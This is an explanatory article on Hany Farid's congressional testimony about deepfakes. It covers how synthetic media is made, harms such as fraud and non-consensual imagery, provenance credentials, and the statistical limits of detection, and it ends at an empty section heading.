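# Hany Farid's congressional testimony on deepfakes and synthetic media

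## Farid's appearances before Congress

Hany Farid is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who specialises in digital forensics, the study of how to tell whether images, recordings and videos are authentic. Since 2019 he has testified to US congressional committees about manipulated media and the companies that host and spread it. He gave his fullest statement on deepfakes to a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee on 19 November 2024.

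A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video made or altered with AI, often to show a real person doing or saying something they never did. Synthetic media is the neutral term for anything AI has generated or altered. Farid uses the two terms almost interchangeably, and by 2024 his definition of a deepfake also included text.

### Image forensics and PhotoDNA

Farid earned his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 1997 and taught at Dartmouth College from 1999 until 2019, when he moved to Berkeley. Much of his research is about the traces that editing leaves in images. Shadows may point to two different light sources, the same patch of pixels may appear twice, or the pixel values may show statistical patterns that arise only when software has enlarged the image or saved it more than once.

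Outside the field he is better known for PhotoDNA, a system he developed with Microsoft in 2008 and 2009 to find known photographs of child sexual abuse among uploaded pictures. The software shrinks each picture to a small greyscale version, divides it into a grid and measures how brightness changes within each cell. The resulting numbers form a content fingerprint, a compact code that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. An online service computes the fingerprint of each upload, compares it with the fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified, and flags close matches. PhotoDNA therefore misses pictures that nobody has identified before, and AI can produce an unlimited number of new ones.

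### What a witness does

A congressional committee invites its witnesses, and the minority party usually chooses at least one of them. Each witness submits a written statement, which the committee prints in full, then speaks for about five minutes and takes questions from members in turn. At a 2023 House hearing on deepfakes, for example, the witnesses swore an oath, a light turned yellow after four minutes and red after five, and members then had five legislative days to send further questions in writing (transcript, House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *Advances in Deepfake Technology*, 2024).

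The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation published the record of the November 2024 hearing as *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025), which also includes Farid's written answers to three senators. After the hearing, senators had until 3 December to submit questions, and witnesses had until 17 December to reply.

Farid spent part of his five minutes of spoken testimony in 2024 on predictive AI, which estimates, for example, who will default on a loan or reoffend on bail. His written statement doesn't cover that subject. The committee prints what a witness submits without vouching for it, so the strength of a claim in testimony depends on the evidence the witness provides.

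### The hearings

| Date | Committee | Hearing | Other witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2019 | House Science, Space, and Technology (Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee) | "Online Imposters and Disinformation" | Siwei Lyu, University at Albany; Camille François, Graphika |
| 16 October 2019 | House Energy and Commerce (two subcommittees jointly) | "Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers" | Steve Huffman, Reddit; Danielle Keats Citron, Boston University; Corynne McSherry, Electronic Frontier Foundation; Katherine Oyama, Google; Gretchen Peters, Alliance to Counter Crime Online |
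| 24 June 2020 | House Energy and Commerce (the same two subcommittees) | "A Country in Crisis: How Disinformation Online Is Dividing the Nation" | Brandi Collins-Dexter, Color of Change; Spencer Overton, Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies; Neil Fried, DigitalFrontiers Advocacy |
| 19 November 2024 | Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation (Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security Subcommittee) | "Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams" | Justin Brookman, Consumer Reports; Mounir Ibrahim, Truepic; Dorota Mani, mother of a deepfake victim |

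The first hearing covered both deepfakes and disinformation campaigns, which Future Caucus described in *Addressing Deepfakes* (2019) as two of the most pressing threats facing democracies. The panel had expertise in both. Lyu, like Farid, worked on detecting forgeries, while François's firm investigated influence operations on social media. Farid was also a senior adviser to the Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns against extremist groups and their use of the internet.

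Twenty days later, Farid testified before the Energy and Commerce Committee at a hearing on Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Deepfakes were a side issue. Two of the other witnesses represented companies that the provision protects. Another, Citron, was a law professor who had helped coin the phrase "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain from being able to dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

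The June 2020 hearing was held by video link. In a memorandum to members, staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce described its subject as social media's role in spreading disinformation about COVID-19 and racial injustice. Farid (2020), in *Disinformation Online and a Country in Crisis*, began with a much longer list of harms, including child sexual abuse material, terrorist recruitment and the sale of illegal drugs. In later written answers, *Additional Questions for the Record* (2020), he told Representative Jan Schakowsky that he wanted to change Section 230 modestly, not abolish it.

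By November 2024 the Senate subcommittee was concerned chiefly with fraud. Its chair, John Hickenlooper, opened by describing how scammers use voice clones to fake kidnappings, and the ranking member, Marsha Blackburn, opened with older Americans' losses to fraud. Mani instead described how boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey had used AI to make sexual images of her 14-year-old daughter and other girls. The school had attributed its light punishments to the lack of state and federal laws. Brookman asked for a stronger Federal Trade Commission and for duties on companies whose tools have mostly harmful uses. Ibrahim argued for provenance, a record of where a piece of content came from and how it changed. His employer, Truepic, sells technology for this, and Farid had disclosed in 2019 that the company paid him as an adviser.

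The senators asked Farid how well detection works and whether it works as well in Spanish, whether a privacy law would have helped, how secure watermarks are, and who should pay when a fake does harm. Blackburn asked what he expected in five or ten years. "Everything is going to get worse," he replied, adding that five years was too far ahead to predict for a technology moving this fast.

### The House hearing of 8 November 2023

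Farid did not testify at "Advances in Deepfake Technology", a hearing that a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a year before the Senate hearing. The four witnesses were Mounir Ibrahim, David Doermann, Sam Gregory and Spencer Overton. Overton had testified with Farid in 2020, and Ibrahim would do so in 2024. Members discussed the case at a New Jersey high school, then a few weeks old, that Mani later described to the Senate.

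Ibrahim, a former diplomat, had seen governments at the United Nations dismiss genuine footage from conflict zones as fake. He argued for attaching a verifiable history to a file when it is created, using the open standard from C2PA, an industry coalition.

Doermann, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, had started a media forensics programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In his *Statement for the Record* (2023) he wrote that defenders will probably never win the race against forgers where harm is concerned, and he urged Congress to legislate. At the hearing he said that finding and removing fakes is no longer enough, because even an algorithm that is right 99.9 per cent of the time produces too many false alarms on a large platform. In 2019 Farid had put Facebook's traffic at about a billion uploads a day, and an error rate of one in a thousand on that volume means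 a million wrong calls daily.

Sam Gregory directs WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people document abuses on video. In *Testimony of Sam Gregory* (2023), he recommended laws against known harms such as sexual deepfakes, provenance systems that protect privacy, and public money for detection tools that journalists and election officials can use. He thought it unreasonable to expect ordinary people to spot a good fake.

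Overton, by then a law professor at George Washington University, focused mainly on who gets hurt. In *Testimony of Spencer Overton* (2023), he cited a company's estimate that 98 per cent of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that 99 per cent of those featured women. He also pointed to racist forgeries and to studies in which detection software made more mistakes on the faces of people of colour.

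Nobody named Farid during the hearing, but a footnote in Gregory's written statement cites a 2022 paper by Sophie Nightingale and Farid as evidence that people do not recognise computer-generated faces. Gregory and Farid agree on this point and therefore both reject advice to look for six fingers or similar flaws, which disappear as the tools improve.

Farid and Gregory disagree more about anonymity. Gregory wanted provenance data to show how a piece of media was made without revealing who made it, since an authoritarian government could use the same records to find a dissident. Farid told the Senate a year later that AI services should verify their users' identities, partly so that creators know they are not anonymous. A service could in principle keep its customers' names on file and leave them out of the content. That would give each man most of what he asked for, but a government could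 still demand the list of names from the company.

### From the 2019 statement to the 2024 statement

Farid's 2019 statement, *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, opens with a rumour in the Italian city of Trent in 1475 that led to the torture of the city's Jewish community and the execution of fifteen people. It then describes India in 2018, where false stories of kidnappers spread on WhatsApp and crowds killed nearly two dozen people. Farid used these cases, neither of which involved a deepfake, to argue that lies had always been capable of leading to deaths, that social media spread them faster and further, and that convincing fake video would now add to the danger.

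In 2019, Farid worried most about deepfakes of powerful people, such as a chief executive announcing a fall in profits, a head of state announcing military action, or a presidential candidate confessing to a crime. He gave non-consensual pornography only half a sentence. His written statement of 2024 lists it first among the harms, followed by child sexual abuse material, fraud and disinformation. Much of the evidence in that statement comes from incidents that had already happened, such as the video call with a fake finance chief that cost a company in Hong Kong $25 million. But his examples of disinformation, including QAnon and the belief that Bill Gates planned to implant microchips, had spread without deepfakes, and he predicted only that AI would speed up such campaigns. By 2024 the abuse of private people had become routine, while the political disasters he described in 2019 were still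 largely a forecast.

Advances in the technology explain much of that change. In 2019 a forger needed hundreds of pictures of a person to put that person's face into a video, which made celebrities and politicians the natural targets. By 2024 one photograph was enough, and a voice could be cloned from about 30 seconds of speech. Anyone could also type a description and get a realistic image, or increasingly a short video, without any source footage. Both statements describe the software as easy to obtain, but because forgers needed less material by 2024, obscurity gave people less protection.

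Farid's requests grew as well. In 2019 he made four:

- Funding agencies should spend at least as much on detecting fakes as on the computer vision and graphics research that makes them possible.
- Researchers should build safeguards into technology that others can turn into a weapon.
- Facebook, Google and Twitter should deploy countermeasures and enforce their own rules.
- Schools and others should teach the public to judge information and avoid scams.

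Farid's 2019 recommendations included no new law. In 2024 he made sixteen numbered recommendations, under headings that run from academic research through creation, distribution and consumption to legislation. They extend to AI developers, advertisers, payment companies and cloud providers, and include a request that Congress rewrite Section 230. He repeated his earlier calls for safeguards in research and for public education. He no longer called for equal research funding, but asked for new money for law enforcement, to fund investigations and victim support. He also dropped his 2019 warning that end-to-end encryption would make disinformation harder to trace.

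Farid's views on regulation probably changed less than the two documents suggest. The Science Committee oversees research agencies, so research funding was an obvious request, whereas the Commerce Committee writes consumer and communications law. Farid was also discussing platform liability with another committee within three weeks of his first appearance.

Farid wrote in 2019 that no existing detector could handle the variety of deepfakes at the speed and scale of the internet, but that technology to authenticate a recording as the camera makes it was ready for wide use. In 2024 he again told senators that marking content at its source was the only approach that worked at that scale. He now also wanted the makers of AI generators to mark their output, so that the same kind of record could be used to identify fakes as well as verify genuine recordings.

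## How deepfakes are made and the harms he described

In his 2024 statement to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, Farid briefly explained how deepfake software works and then discussed the harms one at a time.

### Making an image

The older of the two methods he explained is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two neural networks against each other. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, which training tunes. In a GAN, the generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. Training repeats the same round many times:

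1. The generator produces a batch of faces from random numbers.
2. The discriminator scores those faces along with a batch of real photographs.
3. The training software adjusts the discriminator so that it makes fewer mistakes, and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more.

Ideally, training continues until the discriminator does no better than chance. The generator itself improves over time, as *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* explains. Farid simplified this for the senators, describing a generator that revises a single face until the discriminator classifies it as real. Once trained, the generator no longer needs the discriminator and can produce a new face from each new set of random numbers. StyleGAN, Farid's example, makes very realistic faces this way, but its users have little control over a face's appearance or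 surroundings.

Diffusion models, the newer method, give the user that control. Developers start with billions of captioned images. The training software gradually adds random noise to each image until only noise is left, and the network learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step. Because the model learned from captioned images, a typed description can steer each step towards a picture that fits the words.

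Text-to-video systems extend the same idea, but they must generate 24 to 30 realistic still images for each second of video and also make the movement between them plausible. Farid wrote that systems had failed badly at this only a year before he testified, but that by late 2024 their output was quickly becoming hard to tell from real footage.

### Imitating a real person

To impersonate someone, a forger combines that person's likeness with a performance from somewhere else.

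| Type | What the forger needs | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Lip-sync | A video of the target talking and a new audio track | Changes the mouth to match the new words |
| Face-swap | The target's face and a video of someone else | Replaces the face from eyebrows to chin and cheek to cheek |
| Avatar, or puppet-master | One photograph of the target and a recording of another person | Animates the photograph with that person's movement and speech |
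| Voice clone | A short recording of the target and a script | Reads the script in the target's voice |

Collecting enough images of a person used to be the hard part of making a face-swap. Farid put the number needed at hundreds in 2019, and in 2024 he recalled it as thousands. By then, one image was enough. To demonstrate, he used a free service to put his own face on a prison inmate in an orange jumpsuit.

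Farid put the amount of audio needed to clone a voice at 30 seconds in his written statement and about 20 at the hearing, and he expected it to fall to ten and then five. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023), which he wrote with three colleagues, had already described systems that could work from a few seconds of audio. Voice cloning also let Representative Jennifer Wexton, who has a degenerative brain disease, address the House in her own voice.

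When Senator Blackburn asked whether a federal privacy standard would have protected people, Farid told the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation that the lack of one should be criminal, but that it wouldn't have helped because deepfakes require so little material. He said a LinkedIn photograph is enough for a fake image, and someone at the next table in a café can record enough speech to clone a voice. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports said at the same hearing that scammers buy personal data to find out who a target's relatives are and where the target has been. A privacy law could therefore make scams less convincing even if it didn't stop voice cloning.

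### Whether people can tell

Farid told the senators that people can't distinguish AI-generated faces from real ones, do only slightly better with videos of people talking, and often mistake cloned voices for real ones. The evidence on faces and voices comes from his own research.

The result on faces comes from his 2022 paper with Sophie Nightingale. According to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*, 315 participants each classified 128 faces from a set of 800 and were right 48 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Another 219 people received training and feedback and were right 59 per cent of the time. A third group of 223 rated the synthetic faces 7.7 per cent more trustworthy, on average, than the real ones.

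These were strangers' faces, but an impersonator usually needs to fake someone the victim knows. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) have since reported, in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, that people can't reliably tell AI images of familiar faces from photographs either.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) cloned the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, for *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. The researchers hadn't told them that some of the voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83 per cent of the time. The median was 100 per cent for two real clips of one person and 11 per cent for two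 people with similar voices.

In the other experiment, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and had to say whether it was real. They correctly identified 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the real voices.

Farid reported the 80 and 60 per cent figures accurately, but he left out the figure for real voices, which listeners mistook for fakes about a third of the time. If one call in a hundred used a cloned voice, fewer than two in a hundred of the calls that such listeners flagged as fake would actually be fake.

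The clips averaged about five seconds, which made the test harder, since people did better with longer, unscripted speech. Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. But the listeners could give the task their full attention, which made it easier than judging a real call would be for a frightened parent. Earlier studies, which used less advanced cloning software, had found accuracies of 70 to 80 per cent. Barrington and colleagues disclose that Farid co-founded GetReal Labs, which develops detection tools, so he had a commercial interest in the conclusion that people need more than their ears to detect fakes. He and his co-authors made their recordings and listener data public.

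His claim about video is less well supported. In the same paper, he and his colleagues had described the results for video as mixed. Some studies found that people did barely better than chance, but a large study of fabricated political speeches found that they were right at least 80 per cent of the time. Farid didn't mention that study in his statement, although political speech is the case that matters most for elections.

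### Non-consensual intimate imagery

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Redditor who used the technology to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) in 2017. Farid also described how ordinary research was put to the same use. Computer scientists at Berkeley released pix2pix, a GAN that can, for example, turn a daytime scene into a night-time one. Soon afterwards, its open-source code became the basis of DeepNude, which turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude.

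To show how common the abuse is, Farid cited a survey of 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 per cent reported being victims of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and 1.8 per cent reported creating it. The paper reporting the survey, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), covers only synthetic images, whereas NCII also includes real ones. Its 1.8 per cent figure is for "perpetration", which is broader than creation.

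Farid called these figures "surely a lower bound" because many victims never find out and many perpetrators won't admit what they did. Those are good reasons to expect an undercount, but "surely" is too strong, since a few careless answers can also noticeably inflate a rate this low.

Men were more likely than women to report being victims in the survey, according to a summary by Culture Reframed, a group concerned with pornography's effects on young people. Overton, however, had told the House a year earlier that women appear in 99 per cent of pornographic deepfake videos. The findings can both be true, because the survey counted people while Overton's figure was a share of online videos. A man whom a blackmailer threatens with a fake nude could report being a victim, even though the image may never appear on a pornography site.

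Deepfakes are still a small part of image-based sexual abuse. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a survey across several countries, almost a quarter of respondents reported some form of this abuse. Threats to share an image were the most common form and digitally altered images the least common. That ranking may change, because the 2.2 per cent figure comes from a paper first released in January 2024, and Matlach, Oehmig and von Bredow (2026), in *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Abuse*, write that abuse has soared since AI made it possible for people with minimal technical skill to create realistic images.

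### Child sexual abuse material

Farid's figures for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children's CyberTipline, which gets most of its reports from online services. It received 132,000 reports in 2010, more than 4 million in 2015, 21 million in 2020 and 36 million in 2023.

Nearly all of that growth came before image generators were widely available. Farid wrote that reports of apparently AI-made material began only in 2023 and were "small but steadily increasing" in number, but he gave no count. The totals also depend on how hard companies look for material and how readily they report it, so they don't measure how much abuse takes place.

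They do support the narrower argument that the tipline was already under strain when AI arrived. Because PhotoDNA misses new pictures, somebody has to examine each one to work out whether there is a real child to rescue. Farid also feared that a flood of synthetic material would make abuse seem normal to offenders, but offered no evidence. US law can cover computer-generated images if they are "virtually indistinguishable" from images of a real minor, so making an image without a camera is not necessarily a defence.

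### Fraud

Farid described three large thefts. In 2019, an impostor using a synthetic voice stole $243,000 from a British company. In early 2020, a bank in the United Arab Emirates transferred $35 million after a call in the cloned voice of a company director whom the bank manager knew. The third was the Hong Kong case of 2024. *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026) adds that the company was the engineering firm Arup, that the video call included fakes of other people besides the finance chief, and that the employee sent $25.6 million in fifteen transfers.

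Families get similar calls. In 2023 a mother heard what sounded like her teenage daughter in distress, and a man demanded $50,000 for the girl's life. She phoned her husband and learned that their daughter was safe at home. Ferraro describes a Pennsylvania lawyer who nearly wired $9,000 in bail money for his son in 2020, but stopped when his real son called.

It is hard to know how many such calls involve AI, because people can't reliably recognise cloned voices. Ferraro says only that the lawyer believed he had heard one. The same problem affects a survey Ferraro cites, in which the call-security company Hiya estimated that 26 per cent of UK residents had received a deepfake voice call within a year.

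The FBI published better figures in April 2026, when its annual report on internet crime counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It recorded 22,364 of these complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). PPC Land puts the totals for all internet crime at 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses.

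| FBI figures for 2025 | AI-related losses | All losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Business email compromise | over $30 million | $3 billion | 1% |
| Romance and confidence scams | over $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| All internet crime | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4% |

Business email compromise is the FBI's category for scams in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. Fake calls from relatives in distress, which took up much of the 2024 hearing, cost victims a little over $5 million, well under 1 per cent of all AI-related losses. Victims lost most of the money on investments. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

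The $893 million could overstate or understate deepfake fraud. The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentions AI, so the total leaves out victims who never realised AI was used. It may also include complaints that don't involve deepfakes. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told senators that some investment fraudsters promise that an AI will trade cryptocurrency for the victim (Winters, 2026, in *The AI Deception Machine*), and the total may include complaints about those schemes.

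The federation estimates AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is almost exactly seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total. The federation's figure looks like an adjustment for under-reporting, and adds no independent evidence about AI.

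The totals also don't confirm Blackburn's 2024 suggestion that AI is behind the general rise in fraud. Winters writes that losses exploded once generative AI was commercially available, which he dates to the end of 2023. But on the FBI figures he quotes, reported losses grew faster in percentage terms before that date than after it. They rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $6.9 billion in 2021 (97 per cent), $12.5 billion in 2023 (81 per cent) and $20.9 billion in 2025 (67 per cent). Farid had made the more modest claim that the early thefts were "canaries in the coal mine" and that more would follow, and the 22,364 complaints support it.

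### Disinformation and elections

Farid's evidence on disinformation is mostly polling. In May 2020, 28 per cent of Americans believed that Bill Gates planned to use COVID-19 to bring in mandatory vaccines with tracking microchips. In 2024, 22 per cent did not believe in climate change. In a poll that Farid called recent but did not date, 17 per cent believed in QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a cabal of Satan-worshipping paedophiles, and another 37 per cent were unsure. He concluded that deepfakes would probably be "an accelerant" for disinformation campaigns.

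The polls support the accelerant theory only indirectly, and they could support the opposite conclusion. If tens of millions of people believe in the microchips without having seen a convincing picture, perhaps a lack of convincing pictures isn't what limits disinformation. Farid also noted that 93 per cent of Democrats but only 62 per cent of Republicans believed in climate change. A gap that large suggests that politics strongly influences what people accept, and a better forgery wouldn't necessarily change that. To test the theory, researchers would have to compare how far the same lie spreads, and how many people believe it, with and without a deepfake.

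A more direct example came in January 2024, when tens of thousands of Democratic voters reportedly received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. As Barrington and colleagues recount, a magician made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs, which cost as little as $5 a month. The case shows how cheap and easy such an operation had become, but not how many people stayed home because of it.

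In August 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin and other lawmakers wrote to Meta about false political content on its platforms. The announcement, *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards* (Graham, 2026), describes AI-generated advertisements that impersonated candidates in primaries across the country. It also describes "Emily Hart", a conservative influencer with thousands of subscribers whom a 22-year-old medical student in India had invented with AI tools. Hart didn't impersonate a real person, so a system that protects real people's likenesses would have missed her. The lawmakers gave examples but didn't estimate any effect on votes, so Farid's prediction remains plausible but unproven.

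### The liar's dividend

Farid thought the liar's dividend might be the most pernicious effect, because it works even when nobody has made a fake. He had raised it in 2019, when he asked how society would manage once anyone could plausibly deny any digital evidence.

His example in 2024 was a lawsuit against Tesla. Elon Musk said in a 2016 recording that two Tesla models could already drive themselves more safely than a person. After a young man died in a crash while his Tesla was driving itself, his family sued and cited that claim. Musk's lawyers replied that he, "like many public figures", was the subject of many deepfakes. In the passage Farid quotes, they did not say that this recording was fake. Judge Evette Pennypacker rejected the argument because it would let famous people say whatever they liked and then disown it.

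In the one case Farid described, the attempt to use the liar's dividend failed, but that result may not apply to the wider public. A judge can make each side explain itself and has time to examine where a recording came from, while someone scrolling through social media has only their own eyes and ears. The voice experiment is a better reason to take the danger seriously, because its listeners mistook a third of genuine recordings for fakes without any lawyer or politician urging them to doubt what they heard.

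## Provenance records, watermarks and detection

It is easier to dismiss a genuine recording as fake when nobody can show where it came from. In 2019 Farid proposed a remedy called control-capture, which authenticates real recordings instead of looking for false ones. It has four steps:

1. As a phone or camera makes a recording, its software computes a fingerprint of the content.
2. The software signs the fingerprint cryptographically. It uses a secret key to produce a code that anyone can check but that nobody without the key can forge.
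3. The signed fingerprint goes to a secure central server or to a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to change.
4. Anyone who later finds a copy online can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the stored one.

Farid called the fingerprint a "digital signature", which is easy to confuse with the cryptographic signature in the second step. The fingerprint identifies the content, while the cryptographic signature shows whose key was used to sign the fingerprint and that nobody has changed the fingerprint since.

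Deciding what counts as a match is difficult. Like PhotoDNA's, the fingerprint has to tolerate resizing and recompression, but a fingerprint that is too tolerant might miss a small edit that matters, such as a changed number on a sign. Farid didn't address this in his short statement.

### The three parts of a credential

In 2024 Farid recommended that every AI generation service adopt the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Records made under the standard are called Content Credentials. When Senator Hickenlooper asked how to make watermarks more secure, Farid told the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation that a credential needs three parts, which he compared to the legs of a stool.

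| Part | Where it is | What it adds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | In text attached to the file | States when and how someone made the content, and whether AI was involved | People can delete it, and sharing or editing a file can remove it |
| Watermark | Inside the image, sound or video itself | Stays with the content when the metadata is gone | A skilled attacker can remove it, and some watermarks are weaker than others |
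| Stored fingerprint | On the generator company's server | Can identify a copy that has lost the other two | Heavy editing can prevent a match, and somebody has to search the right database |

A cryptographic signature on the metadata reveals tampering but can't stop someone from deleting the whole record, which is why a fingerprint is also stored.

Hickenlooper had opened the hearing with an AI-made picture of a girl holding a dog after Hurricane Helene. Suppose that the service behind such a picture had used all three parts:

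1. The service writes metadata that identifies the picture as AI-generated and embeds a watermark. It also computes a fingerprint and stores it with a copy of the record.
2. A user posts the picture on a social network, which compresses it and saves a new file without the metadata.
3. Someone else takes a screenshot and reposts it as a news photograph.
4. A fact-checker runs the screenshot through a checking tool. The tool finds no metadata and can't read the damaged watermark, so it computes a fingerprint and searches the service's database.
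5. The tool finds a close match, retrieves the original record and reattaches it to the screenshot.

Recovery works only if the service lets outsiders search its database and the fact-checker's tool is set up to search it. Because the match is approximate, someone should also compare the two pictures before labelling the screenshot. Farid told the senators that no single part was enough and that even the three together were "not bulletproof".

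### What a credential cannot show

These measures don't help if the generator never marks its output. Senator Brian Schatz asked in writing how to label content from open-source systems, whose code anyone can download and change. Farid replied that he knew of no obvious solution that people couldn't easily get around. At the hearing, Ibrahim, of Truepic, called open-source models "ungovernable".

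A missing credential is therefore weak evidence of where a picture came from. The picture may have come from an ordinary camera or a generator that doesn't mark its output, or its record may have been lost. Ibrahim thought people taking real photographs should be free to leave credentials out, so many genuine pictures would have none. Farid called labelling "necessary but not sufficient" and warned that it could give consumers a false sense of security. This danger could grow as more companies comply, because people who are used to seeing labels may trust a fake that lacks one.

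A valid credential also shows only where content came from, not whether it is true. A camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene, or of a screen showing a fake, and a genuine photograph can carry a false caption. An AI label does not mean that the content is deceptive. Representative Wexton, for example, used a synthetic clone of her voice to deliver a speech in her own words.

### Why Farid put marking ahead of detection

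Farid divided the technical measures into proactive techniques, which mark content at creation, and reactive techniques, which examine it after it has spread. He told senators that only proactive techniques worked with billions of uploads a day, but that reactive ones were needed to "clean up the mess" left by people who don't use credentials.

One of his reasons was that analysis takes time. He said investigators could usually work out whether something was fake if they had long enough, but that a social media post had a half-life of 30 to 60 seconds. The half-life is roughly the time a post takes to get half the attention it will ever get. A careful analysis can still help a court or a newspaper, but it comes too late for most people who saw the post.

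Accuracy is the other problem. Farid said that detectors were right 90 to 95 per cent of the time "on a good day" with material from phones and social media. If a platform received a billion uploads a day, the figure he gave for Facebook in 2019, and 1 per cent were fake, it would have 10 million fakes and 990 million real items. A detector that is 95 per cent accurate on both would catch 9.5 million fakes and miss 500,000. It would also wrongly flag 49.5 million real items, so only about 16 per cent of its flags would be right.

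| Accuracy on both real and fake items | Fakes caught per day | Real items wrongly flagged per day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 million | 99 million | 8% |
| 95% | 9.5 million | 49.5 million | 16% |
| 99% | 9.9 million | 9.9 million | 50% |
| 99.9% | 9.99 million | 990,000 | 91% |

How often a flag is right depends as much on the share of fakes as on the detector. If half the items were fake, 95 per cent of the same detector's flags would be right. Detection therefore works better on videos an editor already has reason to doubt than on everything people upload. A platform could set its detector to flag only the clearest cases, which would reduce false alarms but let more fakes through.

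The calculation supports Farid's case against relying on detection alone, but it doesn't show that marking would catch more fakes. Suppose that generators which mark their output produce 60 per cent of the 10 million fakes on the platform. Even if every mark survived, checking for them would find only 6 million fakes, compared with the detector's 9.5 million. The advantage is that the check would wrongly flag very few real items. But the 4 million fakes it missed would probably include many of the worst, because people who intend harm have the most reason to choose a generator that leaves no mark. "Works at scale" fairly describes how reliably, and with how little computation, software can read a credential, but not how many fakes it would find.

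### Spanish and telephone calls

Senator Ben Ray Luján asked whether detectors work as well in Spanish as in English. Farid replied that provenance doesn't depend on language and that many detectors don't either. He gave the same 90 to 95 per cent range for detectors built for a particular language. He said any gap came mostly from training data, in which English was the most common language and Spanish a close second. Farid cited no test results, and his explanation suggests that language-specific tools would do worse in languages with little material online.

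Farid told Senator Amy Klobuchar that cloned voices are harder to detect in phone calls than in online videos because phone lines degrade sound. Checking every call would also mean listening to everyone's conversations. In his written answers, he said the main obstacle was adding detection to phone and voicemail systems, which requires telecommunications companies to cooperate. He had little confidence in them because they hadn't managed to stop ordinary spam calls.

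Farid told Luján that C2PA covers audio as well as images and video. But a relative who answers the phone has no file whose provenance record they can check. Farid proposed putting the burden on companies that offer voice cloning. He also told Senator Maria Cantwell that banks and other financial institutions were starting to introduce AI tools against fraud because they had more incentive than the largest technology companies.

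### Advice to consumers

People most often asked Farid how an ordinary person could tell a real image from a fake. He answered "nothing", meaning that he had no visual clues to offer. He explained that anyone who had learned to look for garbled writing or mismatched earrings would trust the next generation of fakes too much. Hickenlooper had just pointed out the misshapen left hand of the girl in his picture, which is the kind of clue Farid thought people should stop relying on.

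Schatz asked whether consumers could ever trust detection tools instead. Farid saw no obvious, immediate way to make the tools accurate and accessible enough for the average person.

He recommended precautions that don't depend on spotting a fake. A family can agree on a code word and ask for it whenever someone calls unexpectedly for help. Even a caller with a perfect voice clone won't know the word unless someone has revealed it. Brookman suggested the same thing at the hearing, with "rutabaga" as his example, and described a campaign that teaches people to pause for nine seconds before acting on an urgent request.

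A code word is free, but the family has to agree on it beforehand and remember to use it in a panic. It also addresses only a small part of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures, because most of those losses come from investment fraud. For disinformation, Farid proposed a national school programme on checking facts and balancing scepticism with vigilance. He offered no comparable precaution against sexual deepfakes, because people would have to be almost invisible online to protect themselves.

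### Adoption by platforms

Ibrahim told the 2024 hearing that LinkedIn, Meta, YouTube and TikTok had begun to implement the C2PA standard to varying degrees. He said that insurers and other businesses that rely on customers' photographs were adopting provenance because they needed it, but that consumer platforms had little financial reason to. In his written answers a few weeks later, Farid said that many of the largest social media platforms, which he didn't name, were "noticeably absent" from the provenance effort. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, although a platform can adopt part of a standard and still show its users very little.

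A New York Times report, copied in the online forum thread *The Concept of Post Fact Society*, describes an AI-generated video of a newscaster and a woman's arrest that ran on Facebook without a label. Hundreds of commenters seemed to believe it. The report also says that companies had started charging to remove visible watermarks. The Times analysed more than 3,000 users' comments on a TikTok video about food stamps and found that nearly two-thirds responded as if it were real. These examples show that labels can fail to reach people, but they don't measure how often platforms lose or hide them.

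### The European labelling duty

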